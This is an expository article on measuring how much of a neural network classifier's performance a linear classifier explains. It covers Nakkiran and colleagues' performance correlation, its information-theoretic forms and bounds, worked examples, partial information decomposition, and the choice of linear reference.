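# Measuring how much of a neural network's performance a linear classifier explains

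## The question and the concepts it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks are now the usual choice for images, sound and text. A linear classifier is much simpler, since it only multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Neural networks are usually more accurate when both learn the same task, which raises the question of how much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure this and used it to argue that ordinary training fits the linearly predictable part of a task first.

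Accuracy alone does not show whether two classifiers get the same examples right. Given 100 photographs, half of animals and half of objects, two classifiers might each get 75 right. They may be right on the same 75, or they may share as few as 50 correct answers, with each right on 25 that the other gets wrong. So a network whose accuracy passes through 75% during training might be doing what a linear classifier does, or it might have found something unrelated that works equally well. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about comparing learning algorithms in general, noting that accuracy alone does not reveal whether two models err in the same regions of the input space.

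Counting how often the network and the linear classifier give the same answer is less informative than it may seem, because most of their agreement can follow from their accuracies alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, still agree on 90.5% of items. At 75% accuracy, the same formula gives 62.5%.

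### Linear classifiers, networks and training

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier on raw inputs takes these numbers directly, with no other network extracting features first. It multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "object" if the total is positive and "animal" otherwise. The inputs for which the total is exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two input numbers and its flat equivalent in 3,072-dimensional space when there are 3,072.

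Flat boundaries cannot express every rule. Suppose the input is two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is "yes" when they are equal and "no" otherwise. No straight line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0).

A neural network gets around this by stacking weighted sums in layers. Between layers, it passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. These functions let the boundary bend. The network can still imitate a linear classifier, but its architecture doesn't force training to produce one, which is why comparing the two is informative.

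Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a short way in that direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Nakkiran and colleagues used batches of 64 for their main image networks, so an epoch there is about 780 steps. Let $F_t$ be the class that the network predicts after $t$ steps, $L$ the prediction of the linear classifier that serves as the reference, and $Y$ the true label. All three are random variables because they depend on a randomly drawn input. The subscript is omitted where the time of measurement does not matter.

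*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes how SGD trains a perceptron, a single linear unit, to separate points in two rectangles on a plane. The boundary starts as an arbitrary line and turns towards a "naive" classifier. It then rotates to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that accounts for the spread of the points as well as the centres of the classes, and after that moves closer still to the best available line. Because this example is simple enough to draw, we can see which classifier SGD has reached at each stage. We can't do this for a network with many layers and thousands of input dimensions, so we have to measure its predictions instead.

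Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples that SGD uses, and test accuracy is the share on held-out examples from the same source. A large network can memorise its training set, including mislabelled examples, so training accuracy can reach 100% while test accuracy stays well below. Only test accuracy measures generalization, the ability to be right about new inputs.

### Success in bits

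There is no obvious way to divide 75% accuracy into a part that the linear classifier accounts for and a remainder. Information, as defined in information theory, can be divided this way. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) equates gaining information with reducing uncertainty, where ruling out half of the probability provides one bit.

Entropy, written $H$, is the average amount of information that learning an outcome provides, which is also the uncertainty beforehand. For a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability $p$ it takes a form that *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) calls the binary entropy:

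$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A balanced label, with half the inputs in each class, has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits if 90% of the inputs belong to one class, and to zero if all of them do.

Conditional entropy, $H(Y|F)$, is the uncertainty about the label that remains on average once one has seen the prediction $F$. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|F).$$

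The mutual information between prediction and label is zero when the two are independent. It is never larger than the smaller of their entropies, so for yes/no variables it is at most 1 bit.

Accuracy converts into mutual information when the labels are balanced and the classifier errs equally often on both classes. Before seeing the prediction the uncertainty is 1 bit. Whichever class the classifier predicts, the prediction is right with probability equal to the accuracy, $a$, so the uncertainty left over is $h(a)$. Hence

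$$I(F;Y) = 1 - h(a).$$

| Accuracy | Mutual information with the label | Task on which the best linear classifier reaches about this accuracy, in Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.019 bits | CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five |
| 75% | 0.189 bits | CIFAR-10, animals against objects |
| 87% | 0.443 bits | MNIST (handwritten digits), 0–4 against 5–9 |
| 99% | 0.919 bits | none |

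For classifiers that do better than chance, more accuracy always means more information under these conditions, and Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly say that the choice between accuracy and information makes no qualitative difference. But equal gains in accuracy don't add equal amounts of information. The first 8 points above chance add almost nothing, the 12 points from 75% to 87% add about a quarter of a bit, and the 12 points from 87% to 99% add nearly half a bit. The early part of an information curve therefore looks flatter than the same part of an accuracy curve.

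The conversion from accuracy to bits assumes balanced labels and errors that fall evenly on both classes. Suppose 90 of 100 images show animals and 10 show objects. A classifier that always answers "animal" is 90% accurate but has no mutual information with the label. A classifier that catches all 10 objects but mistakes 15 animals for objects is only 85% accurate, yet it carries 0.226 bits. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno call this the accuracy paradox, and they documented it by going through every possible table of right and wrong answers for classifiers with two, three and four classes. Nakkiran and colleagues balanced the labels in their animals-against-objects task by using four classes of each and leaving out two animal classes. Errors may still fall unevenly, so the table's bit values are approximations for such tasks.

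What remains is to ask how much the network's prediction adds for someone who already has the linear classifier's. Conditional mutual information answers this:

$$I(F;Y|L) = H(Y|L) - H(Y|F,L).$$

The conditional mutual information between $F$ and the label given $L$ is the uncertainty about the label after seeing $L$, minus the uncertainty after seeing both $L$ and $F$. For the two classifiers with 75% accuracy, if each kind of error is split evenly between animals and objects, seeing $L$ alone leaves $h(0.75) = 0.811$ bits of uncertainty.

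- If both classifiers are right on the same 75 photographs, they give identical answers throughout, because with two classes two wrong answers are also the same answer. Seeing $F$ changes nothing, and the conditional mutual information is 0.
- If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 62.5% of the photographs and are right on 90% of those. Where they disagree, the label is a coin flip. The remaining uncertainty is $0.625 \times 0.469 + 0.375 \times 1 = 0.668$ bits, so $F$ adds 0.143 bits.
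- If their errors never coincide, every answer they agree on is correct. They disagree on half the photographs, which leaves 0.5 bits, and $F$ adds 0.311 bits.

The last figure correctly exceeds the 0.189 bits that $F$ carries alone. When the errors never coincide, agreement between the classifiers is also evidence about $Y$, which a single classifier can't provide. The accuracies are the same in all three cases, so the conditional quantity distinguishes situations that accuracy curves cannot. Nakkiran and colleagues treat $I(F;Y|L)$ as the part of the network's success that the linear classifier doesn't explain, and subtract it from $I(F;Y)$ to get their measure, the performance correlation.

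### Two claims about training

Nakkiran and colleagues used the measure to support two claims. The first is that early in training, until the network roughly matches a linear classifier's performance, almost all of its gains come from learning a function that correlates with that classifier. The second is that the network then improves by learning non-linear aspects of the task, but continues to do well on the inputs that the linear classifier handled, even if training continues until the network fits every training example.

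They limit both claims to "natural settings", meaning the architectures, random starting weights and data that people use in practice, and to plain SGD without additions that favour simple solutions, such as dropout or early stopping. The choice of optimizer may matter a good deal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training rules on two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights learns the components of the solution one after another, the largest first. Spectral gradient descent, which the paper studies to understand the Muon optimizer, learns them all at the same speed. This result bears on the 2019 claims only by analogy, because a linear classifier would explain all of a linear network's performance. It does show that networks don't automatically learn in order of simplicity.

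The claim about early gains could easily have been false. Networks can represent far more functions than linear classifiers can, so one might expect each gain in accuracy to be partly linear and partly nonlinear from the first epoch on.

A puzzle about generalization motivated this work. Networks with millions of weights train on comparatively few examples and still do well on new ones. Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the richness of the set of functions a model can represent, but for networks of this size the bounds are too loose to be informative. For most realistic tasks, there are also weight settings that fit the training set perfectly and do arbitrarily badly on test data. Training accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why trained networks generalize, and the explanation must involve which of the many perfect fits SGD finds.

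The two claims offer a partial answer. A linear classifier has few weights compared with a deep network, and one that does well on the training data tends to do about as well on new data. If SGD finds something close to such a classifier first, the network generalizes at that point. If later training does not undo this, the final network generalizes at least that well, however much noise it has memorised. Both claims are necessary, because learning a nearly linear classifier early would not explain why the final network generalizes if later training undid it.

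How much of a network's generalization the linear part can explain depends on how well a linear classifier performs. On the task of telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the best linear classifier reaches about 58% accuracy, or 0.019 bits of information about the label, whereas an 18-layer network reaches more than 90%, or at least 0.53 bits. The linear part is therefore at most about 4% of the network's information about the label on this task. Nakkiran and colleagues accept that retaining the linear part explains only some of the generalization, and they conjecture that the same pattern repeats with more complex reference models. They leave open why the linear phase happens.

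Other researchers have since described the preference for simple solutions in different terms, and their findings are easily confused with this one. According to *Position* (2026), a survey of what training dynamics can contribute to a science of AI, Refinetti and colleagues established in 2023 that networks learn statistics of the data in order, starting with the differences between class averages, then how input values vary together, and only later the finer structure. Separate work on "spectral bias" finds that networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The first finding is about the data's statistics and the second is about the shape of the learned function, whereas the performance correlation compares two sets of answers to the same questions.

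### Agreeing with a linear classifier without being linear

A linear classifier can explain a network even if the network's decision boundary is curved, as Nakkiran and colleagues show with an example. They trained a network with three layers of width 100 on points that vary in essentially one dimension. They labeled the points with a linear rule and corrupted 10% of the labels. After a few hundred steps of SGD, the decision boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the training points, but where the points lay, the network's answers still closely matched those of a linear classifier.

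The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training points, so it doesn't favor any particular boundary shape in regions without data. In another illustration by Nakkiran and colleagues, the points fill a disc and a wavy curve separates the classes. An almost straight boundary does appear there early in training, since there is data nearly everywhere to constrain it. In slides for their conference talk, they call the first situation "linear on distribution" and the second "linear everywhere". Their claims concern only the weaker property, linear on distribution.

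In an earlier version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues describe a linear classifier that agrees highly with the network's predictions. In the version published at NeurIPS, they write instead that the *correct* predictions of the two agree. This fits the measure better, since mutual information with the label doesn't capture similarities that don't help predict the label.

Later summaries do not always keep this distinction. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does, reporting that a linear classifier can explain the early predictions of a highly non-linear network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks as "starting with a linear model", which is too strong if taken literally. The difference matters in practice because a network and a linear classifier that match on test images from one source may differ on images from another, and a performance correlation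 measured on the original test set would not reveal this.

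## The performance correlation measure, with worked examples

Nakkiran and colleagues define the performance correlation of a network classifier $F$ and a linear reference $L$ as

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L).$$

The second term is the part $L$ does not explain. The difference is the information in $F$ about $Y$ that is redundant once $L$ is known, and like both terms it is measured in bits. Dividing the difference by $I(F;Y)$ gives the share that $L$ explains.

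If $F$ adds nothing to $L$, the unexplained part is zero, so $\mu$ equals $I(F;Y)$ and the share is 1. If $F$ is just as useful to someone who has $L$ as to someone who doesn't, the two terms cancel and $\mu$ is zero. $\mu$ can also be negative, when $F$ is more useful in combination with $L$ than alone.

### Three equal forms and their bounds

The chain rule for mutual information concerns someone who learns two predictions one after the other. The total information gained about the label doesn't depend on the order:

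$$I(F,L;Y) = I(L;Y) + I(F;Y|L) = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y|F).$$

Moving the two conditional terms to opposite sides gives

$$I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L) = I(L;Y) - I(L;Y|F).$$

The left side defines $\mu$. The right side is the same expression with $F$ and $L$ swapped, so the amount of the network's information that $L$ accounts for always equals the amount of $L$'s information that the network accounts for.

Applying the chain rule to the information that $L$ and $Y$ jointly carry about $F$ gives another pair of equal sums:

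$$I(F;L,Y) = I(F;Y) + I(F;L|Y) = I(F;L) + I(F;Y|L).$$

Rearranging again gives

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;L) - I(F;L|Y).$$

$I(F;L)$ measures how strongly the two sets of predictions depend on each other, for whatever reason. $I(F;L|Y)$ measures the dependence that remains among photographs of the same class, for instance because both classifiers mistake the same animals for objects.

Writing every term as an entropy makes the symmetry complete:

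$$\mu = H(F)+H(L)+H(Y)-H(F,L)-H(F,Y)-H(L,Y)+H(F,L,Y),$$

where $H(F,L)$ is the uncertainty about the pair of predictions taken together, and so on. Any of the three variables can trade places with any other without changing the value. So nothing in the formula makes $L$ the thing that explains and $F$ the thing that needs explaining. That direction comes from outside, and Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly attribute part of $F$'s performance to $L$ only when $L$ is the simpler model of the two.

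The upper bounds follow from one fact, that conditional mutual information is never negative. Conditioning on $L$ means sorting the photographs into groups by $L$'s answer, measuring the ordinary mutual information between $F$ and $Y$ inside each group, and averaging. Ordinary mutual information is never negative, so neither is the average. Each of the three forms of $\mu$ subtracts a conditional mutual information from an ordinary one, and therefore

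$$\mu_Y(F;L) \le \min\{I(F;Y),\; I(L;Y),\; I(F;L)\}.$$

Because $\mu$ is at most $I(F;Y)$, the explained share cannot exceed 1. Because $\mu$ is also at most $I(L;Y)$, the share is limited further once the network outperforms the linear reference. For example, if the linear reference is 75% accurate (0.189 bits) and the network has reached 95% (0.714 bits), the share can be at most $0.189/0.714 = 0.26$, even if the network still does everything the linear reference does. This limit falls as the network improves, so a falling share late in training doesn't necessarily mean the network has stopped doing what the linear reference does. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore state their claim about later training in terms of $\mu$ itself, which should stay near $I(L;Y)$.

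There is a lower bound as well. Dropping the first term of each form, which is never negative, leaves

$$\mu_Y(F;L) \ge -\min\{I(F;Y|L),\; I(L;Y|F),\; I(F;L|Y)\},$$

so with yes/no variables $\mu$ cannot go below −1 bit.

### Four networks compared with the same linear reference

Take 1,600 photographs, 800 of animals and 800 of objects, and a linear reference that is right on 600 of each. Its accuracy is 75% and it carries 0.189 bits about the label. Compare it with four networks:

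- The exact copy always gives the same answer as the linear reference.
- The network with unrelated errors is also 75% accurate. Within each class, it is as likely to be wrong where the linear reference is right as where it is wrong.
- The network with non-overlapping errors is 75% accurate too, but it is never wrong on a photograph that the linear reference gets wrong.
- The noisy copy gives the linear reference's answer on a random 80% of photographs and the opposite answer on the other 20%. It is right on $0.8\times0.75 + 0.2\times0.25 = 65\%$ of them.

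The table below gives the complete joint distribution for each network, as counts of photographs.

| Label | Network's answer | Linear reference's answer | Exact copy | Unrelated errors | Non-overlapping errors | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | animal | animal | 600 | 450 | 400 | 480 |
| animal | animal | object | 0 | 150 | 200 | 40 |
| animal | object | animal | 0 | 150 | 200 | 120 |
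| animal | object | object | 200 | 50 | 0 | 160 |
| object | animal | animal | 200 | 50 | 0 | 160 |
| object | animal | object | 0 | 150 | 200 | 120 |
| object | object | animal | 0 | 150 | 200 | 40 |
| object | object | object | 600 | 450 | 400 | 480 |

The first three networks come from the earlier comparison of two classifiers with 75% accuracy, where the unexplained part was 0, 0.143 and 0.311 bits. Subtracting each from 0.189 bits gives a $\mu$ of 0.189, 0.046 and −0.123 bits. The explained shares are 1, 0.24 and −0.65.

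For the noisy copy, 75% of the photographs that the linear reference calls animals are animals. The proportion is the same whether the network also calls them animals (480 of 640) or calls them objects (120 of 160). Because the network's answer doesn't change this proportion, the unexplained part is zero and $\mu$ equals all the information that the network carries, $1-h(0.65) = 0.066$ bits.

The next table collects these results along with the terms of the other two forms, each rounded separately. $I(L;Y)$ is 0.189 bits throughout.

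| Network | $I(F;Y)$ | $I(F;Y\mid L)$ | $I(L;Y\mid F)$ | $I(F;L)$ | $I(F;L\mid Y)$ | $\mu$ | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1 |
| Unrelated errors | 0.189 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.24 |
| Non-overlapping errors | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.123 | −0.123 | −0.65 |
| Noisy copy | 0.066 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.278 | 0.212 | 0.066 | 1 |

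Both copies have an explained share of 1, although one is 75% accurate and the other 65%. The share measures how much of a network's performance the linear reference explains, not how well the network performs. The noisy copy also lacks a good deal of the linear reference's information about $Y$, since $I(L;Y|F)$ is 0.123 bits. A network early in training could likewise perform weakly while the linear reference fully explains its performance. Nakkiran and colleagues' claim about early training therefore requires both that the explained share stay near 1 up to step $T_0$ and that the network carry about as much information about $Y$ as the linear reference does at $T_0$.

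A network with a share of 1 can also be right where the linear reference is wrong. The noisy copy is right, by chance, on 80 of the 400 photographs that the linear reference gets wrong. But it is wrong on 240 that the linear reference gets right, and when the two answers to a photograph differ, you can't tell from them whether the change was a correction.

The network with unrelated errors has a positive share only because its predictions and those of the linear reference are both correlated with the label. A modest positive share is therefore weak evidence that a network behaves like a linear classifier, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compute the share for a null classifier that is as accurate as the linear reference but makes random errors.

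### Why not measure the dependence between the two classifiers directly?

Nakkiran and colleagues reject $I(F;L)$ as a way of comparing the network with the linear reference because it reflects any correlation between the two sets of predictions, whether or not that correlation helps to predict the label. It seems simpler only in that it needs no labels. Their example is a linear classifier whose output passes through random noise. The noise makes $I(F;L)$ much smaller than 1 bit, which might suggest that the network and the linear classifier have little in common, but $\mu$ equals all of $I(F;Y)$.

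The noisy copy above is a version of this example. $I(F;L)$ drops from 1 bit for the exact copy to 0.278 bits for the noisy one, but in both cases the network's success comes entirely from the linear reference. In their conference slides, Nakkiran and colleagues say that, in general, the performance correlation measure is unaffected by any non-linear component of the network that does not help predict the label.

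$I(F;L)$ can also overstate how much of the network's performance the linear classifier explains. For example, two classifiers might both answer "animal" for dark photographs and "object" for bright ones, on a task where brightness is unrelated to the label. They always agree, so $I(F;L)$ is 1 bit if half of the photographs are dark. But their answers carry no information about the label, so $I(F;Y)$ is zero, and $\mu$ is zero because $I(F;Y)$ bounds it.

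When the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues was under review at NeurIPS, one of its three reviewers asked what advantage $\mu$ had over $I(F;L)$, adding that "if I(F, L) = 0, then the proposed metric is also 0". The network with non-overlapping errors is a counterexample. It agrees with the linear reference on exactly half of the photographs, so $I(F;L)$ is zero, but $\mu$ is −0.123 bits.

Since $\mu = I(F;L) - I(F;L|Y)$, when $I(F;L)$ is zero, $\mu$ equals $-I(F;L|Y)$, which is zero or negative. Jakulin and Bratko's *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* gives the same rule for any three variables when two of them are independent. The reviewer's remark holds only if the classifiers' predictions are also independent within each class.

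That condition is very restrictive. Suppose that the labels are balanced and that each classifier errs equally often on both classes. Two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ whose errors are unrelated within each class agree on a proportion

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

of the photographs. $I(F;L)$ is zero only if this proportion is one half, which requires $a$ or $b$ to be exactly 50%. For two classifiers that both do better than chance, then, a zero $I(F;L)$ always comes with a negative $\mu$.

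The discussion seems to have changed the paper. In the preprint of May 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues gave only the two forms of $\mu$ that start from $I(F;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$. The conference version adds the form that starts from $I(F;L)$, the bound that goes with it, and the paragraph about the noisy linear classifier. After Nakkiran and colleagues replied, the reviewer agreed that the metric is better than mutual information and suggested including the explanation in the paper, but didn't raise the score because of doubts about how new the empirical findings were.

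### A network that starts with the linear classifier's mistakes

The same reviewer also asked whether the curve of $\mu$ over training would look much the same if the network began by learning to classify exactly the examples that the linear classifier gets wrong. If so, the curve couldn't support the claim that networks learn the linear part first.

We can check this by following two imaginary networks from chance to perfect accuracy, using the same 75% accurate linear reference. One network learns the linear part first. It is a noisy copy of the reference at 62.5% accuracy and an exact copy at 75%, and it then corrects the reference's mistakes while keeping all its right answers. The other network, from the reviewer's scenario, first learns to classify all the photographs the reference gets wrong while guessing on the rest, which makes it 62.5% accurate. It then improves steadily on the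 rest.

| Network accuracy | $I(F;Y)$ | $\mu$, linear part first | $\mu$, linear classifier's mistakes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62.5% | 0.046 | 0.046 | −0.159 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.189 | −0.123 |
| 87.5% | 0.456 | 0.163 | −0.010 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

The two networks' $\mu$ curves look very different, even though their accuracy curves could be identical. In the reviewer's scenario, $\mu$ falls below zero as soon as the network starts to learn and stays negative until the network is about 88% accurate.

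The network in the reviewer's scenario is much more useful as a check on the linear reference than as a predictor on its own. Its answers are 62.5% accurate and give only 0.046 bits of information about the label, but they add 0.204 bits once the linear reference's answers are known. When the two classifiers agree, they are always right, because they are never both wrong. When they disagree, the linear reference is right 60% of the time.

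The bottom row of the table partly supports the reviewer's worry. Any network that reaches perfect accuracy has $\mu = I(L;Y)$, because its output already determines the label and $L$ adds no information. This final value is the same whatever order the network learned in, and near-perfect networks come close to it too, so a measurement at the end of training gives little information about the beginning. Evidence for the order of learning has to come from the early part of the curve, especially the steps up to $T_0$.

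In the linear-first column, $\mu$ dips at 87.5% even though this network never loses a correct answer. At that point the network has corrected half of the linear reference's mistakes. It is always right on the photographs where the two classifiers disagree, and right on 86% of those where they agree. The linear reference's answer therefore still adds 0.026 bits of information about the label to the network's answer, and $\mu$ falls short of $I(L;Y)$ by that amount. Small dips in $\mu$ during later training don't by themselves mean that the network has forgotten something.

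### An older quantity with a changeable sign

The formula for $\mu$ is much older than its use on neural networks. McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, used transmitted information to measure association in tables of counts with several dimensions, of which the table of 1,600 photographs is an example. His quantity for three variables is now known as interaction information:

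$$I(F;Y|L) - I(F;Y) = -\mu_Y(F;L).$$

*Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) quotes McGill's description of interaction information as the gain or loss in information transmitted between two of the variables due to knowing the third. Anthony Bell introduced co-information in 2003. It has the same size as interaction information but the opposite sign when the number of variables is odd. For three variables, co-information is exactly $\mu$.

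Nakkiran and colleagues cite both McGill and Bell in a footnote. They added the choice of variables (a network in training, a simple reference model and the label) and the interpretation of the result as explained performance. Jakulin and Bratko had already applied the quantity to machine learning, using it to find which input features of a dataset are redundant and which are informative only in combination. They note that researchers in several disciplines had rediscovered it under different names. Comparing results across this literature requires checking the sign convention, because a positive interaction information corresponds to a negative $\mu$.

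Jakulin and Bratko's everyday example of redundancy is the weather. Rain and lightning tend to occur together, and storms partly explain why. Someone who already knows there is a storm learns less about lightning from the rain, so $\mu$, as defined here, is positive.

The standard example of the opposite case is the "exclusive or" rule, which no straight line can express. Suppose $F$ and $L$ are independent coin flips and $Y$ is "yes" exactly when they differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about $Y$, but both together determine it. So $I(F;Y)$ is zero, $I(F;Y|L)$ is 1 bit, and $\mu$ is −1 bit, the lowest possible value for yes/no variables.

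### Redundancy minus synergy

A quantity that is sometimes negative can't literally be a part of the network's information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain the negative values by splitting what two sources reveal about a target into four parts, none of them negative. This is known as partial information decomposition. With the network and the linear reference as sources and the label as target, the parts are:

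- redundancy $R$, the information that either classifier provides alone
- unique information $U_F$, which only the network provides
- unique information $U_L$, which only the linear reference provides
- synergy $S$, the information that is available only from both together

The measurable quantities are sums of these parts:

$$I(F;Y) = R + U_F, \qquad I(L;Y) = R + U_L, \qquad I(F,L;Y) = R + U_F + U_L + S.$$

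The unexplained part is $I(F,L;Y) - I(L;Y)$, which works out as $U_F + S$. Subtracting it from $I(F;Y)$ gives

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = (R + U_F) - (U_F + S) = R - S.$$

The performance correlation is the redundancy of the two classifiers minus their synergy, so it is negative when the synergy is larger. The unexplained part includes the synergy, which is information that the network doesn't have on its own. The unexplained part can therefore exceed the network's entire information about the label, as it does for the network with non-overlapping errors.

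The three equations above contain four unknowns, so calculating the four parts requires a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer first measure how much information each source provides, on average, about each value of the target, here "animal" or "object". For each value they take the smaller of the two amounts, then average over the values. In the four examples, each classifier is equally informative about both classes, so this redundancy is the smaller of $I(F;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$.

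| Network | $R$ | $U_F$ | $U_L$ | $S$ | $\mu = R - S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Unrelated errors | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.046 |
| Non-overlapping errors | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | −0.123 |
| Noisy copy | 0.066 | 0 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.066 |

The three networks with 75% accuracy all have the same redundancy here, although one copies the linear reference and another never shares an error with it. This is because Williams and Beer's redundancy depends only on how each classifier separately relates to the label, not on whether the classifiers succeed on the same photographs. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposes a geometric alternative. According to the paper, Williams and Beer's definition has several essential properties of a redundancy measure but isn't fully satisfactory, and researchers have not agreed on how best to measure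 redundancy and synergy.

This disagreement affects the entries in the table but not the identity $\mu = R - S$, which follows from the three sums under any definition of redundancy. In every non-negative decomposition, the redundancy is therefore at least $\mu$ and the synergy is at least $-\mu$. The network with non-overlapping errors must have at least 0.123 bits of synergy with the linear reference.

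Because $\mu$ is a difference, a value of zero doesn't show that a network and a linear reference have nothing in common. Their overlap and their complementarity may cancel out. Williams and Beer give an example with half a bit each of redundancy and synergy, where the difference is zero. Researchers traditionally treated the two as mutually exclusive, taking a positive co-information to mean redundancy and a negative one to mean synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts.

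### Can the measure be negative in practice?

Nakkiran and colleagues note in a footnote that $\mu$ can be negative, but that it is always non-negative under weak assumptions that hold in practice. One such assumption is that both classifiers have significant test accuracy, and another is that $H(Y|F,L) \ge \min\{H(Y|F), H(Y|L)\}$.

The assumption about entropies guarantees a non-negative $\mu$, but it is a strong one. Seeing both predictions can't leave more uncertainty about $Y$ than seeing only one, so $H(Y|F,L)$ is always at most the minimum on the right. The inequality can therefore hold only as an equality, which means that one classifier's prediction adds no information about $Y$ once the other's is known. The exact copy and the noisy copy meet this condition. The network with unrelated errors doesn't, although its $\mu$ is still positive, and neither would almost any real pair of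 classifiers that make some different mistakes.

For the assumption about accuracy, the natural test is the least favourable case. Let both classifiers have accuracy $a$, with balanced labels and errors that fall evenly on both classes. For a given accuracy, $\mu$ is then smallest when the errors never overlap. The classifiers disagree on a proportion $2(1-a)$ of the photographs, where the label is a coin flip, and they are always right elsewhere. So $H(Y|F,L) = 2(1-a)$, and

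$$\mu = [1 - h(a)] - [h(a) - 2(1-a)] = 3 - 2a - 2h(a).$$

| Accuracy of both classifiers | $\mu$ with non-overlapping errors |
|---|---|
| 58% | −0.123 |
| 67% | −0.170 |
| 75% | −0.123 |
| 82% | 0.000 |
| 87% | 0.145 |
| 90% | 0.262 |

The value is lowest at an accuracy of two thirds and becomes positive only above about 82%. On handwritten digits, where the best linear classifier reaches about 87%, accuracy alone rules out a negative value when the network matches the linear reference. It does not rule one out on the two CIFAR-10 tasks, where the linear accuracies are about 75% and 58%. The explained share can also become extremely negative when the information in its denominator is small. At 58% accuracy each classifier carries only 0.019 bits, so a $\mu$ of −0.123 corresponds to a share of about −6.6.

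Still, the footnote is probably right in practice, because the errors of real classifiers are unlikely to overlap so little. Two 75% classifiers with unrelated errors are both wrong on 6.25% of the photographs. Under the same assumptions as before, $\mu$ becomes negative only when that share falls below about 3.6%. Classifiers trained on the same photographs should normally err together more often than chance, because some photographs are hard for both. For equally accurate classifiers, any overlap at or above the chance level keeps $\mu$ from being negative. The guarantee thus comes from how the errors overlap, and high accuracy helps only by leaving less room for the overlap to fall below chance.

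## Choosing and training the linear reference

A network can behave exactly like one linear classifier and still have a low explained share if it is compared with a different one. Anyone computing the measure must therefore choose the reference's inputs, its training targets, its training method, and how to sort the classes into two groups.

### Raw inputs or hidden features

Nakkiran and colleagues give the reference the same inputs as the network, which for images are the pixel values. The reference can instead take the values from one of the network's hidden layers. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this kind of classifier as a tool for studying networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and called it a probe. A probe is trained separately and does not affect the network, so they compare probes to thermometers placed at many points.

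A probe on a hidden layer can succeed where no linear classifier on the raw inputs could. In the "exclusive or" example, where the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, a hidden layer might compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. These values add up to 1 when the inputs differ and to 0 when they are equal, so a probe on them can classify all four cases correctly. A linear classifier on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets at most three right.

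The probe is linear in the hidden values but not in the inputs, because the layer below it is non-linear. If we used it as $L$, the performance correlation would count that layer's non-linear computation as part of what the linear reference explains. At the last hidden layer, the measure would be almost uninformative, since the network's output layer is already a linear classifier on those values. A good probe there should give nearly the same answers as the network whenever the output layer is well adjusted, so the explained share would be close to 1 both early and late in training.

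Even untrained layers can greatly reduce a probe's error. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small image network for recognising the ten MNIST digits while its weights were still random. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network. The random layers rearranged the information about the digit so that a linear classifier could use more of it. They can't have added any, since each layer only transforms what it receives.

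Probes are the right tool for testing whether a network's last layer makes good use of the features below it. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split a network into an encoder (everything up to the last hidden layer) and a readout (the final linear layer). At successive points in training, they freeze the encoder, fit a new probe to its output, and compare the probe's accuracy with the network's. If the probe does much better, the features are good and the readout is using them badly.

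Chou and colleagues study, among other cases, a network trained on MNIST that shows grokking, meaning that it fits its training images early but does well on new ones only much later. The training recipe, from earlier work, uses 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and multiplies the starting weights by more than four. They found that the probe's accuracy fell during the long wait before test accuracy rose, so training was making the features worse. When they removed the unusual parts of the recipe, the delay disappeared.

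A raw-pixel reference would not have revealed this, because it stays the same while the network changes. This makes it suitable for the performance correlation. A claim about what a network learns first requires a fixed comparison, and a probe refitted at every step changes along with the network.

### True labels or the network's own answers

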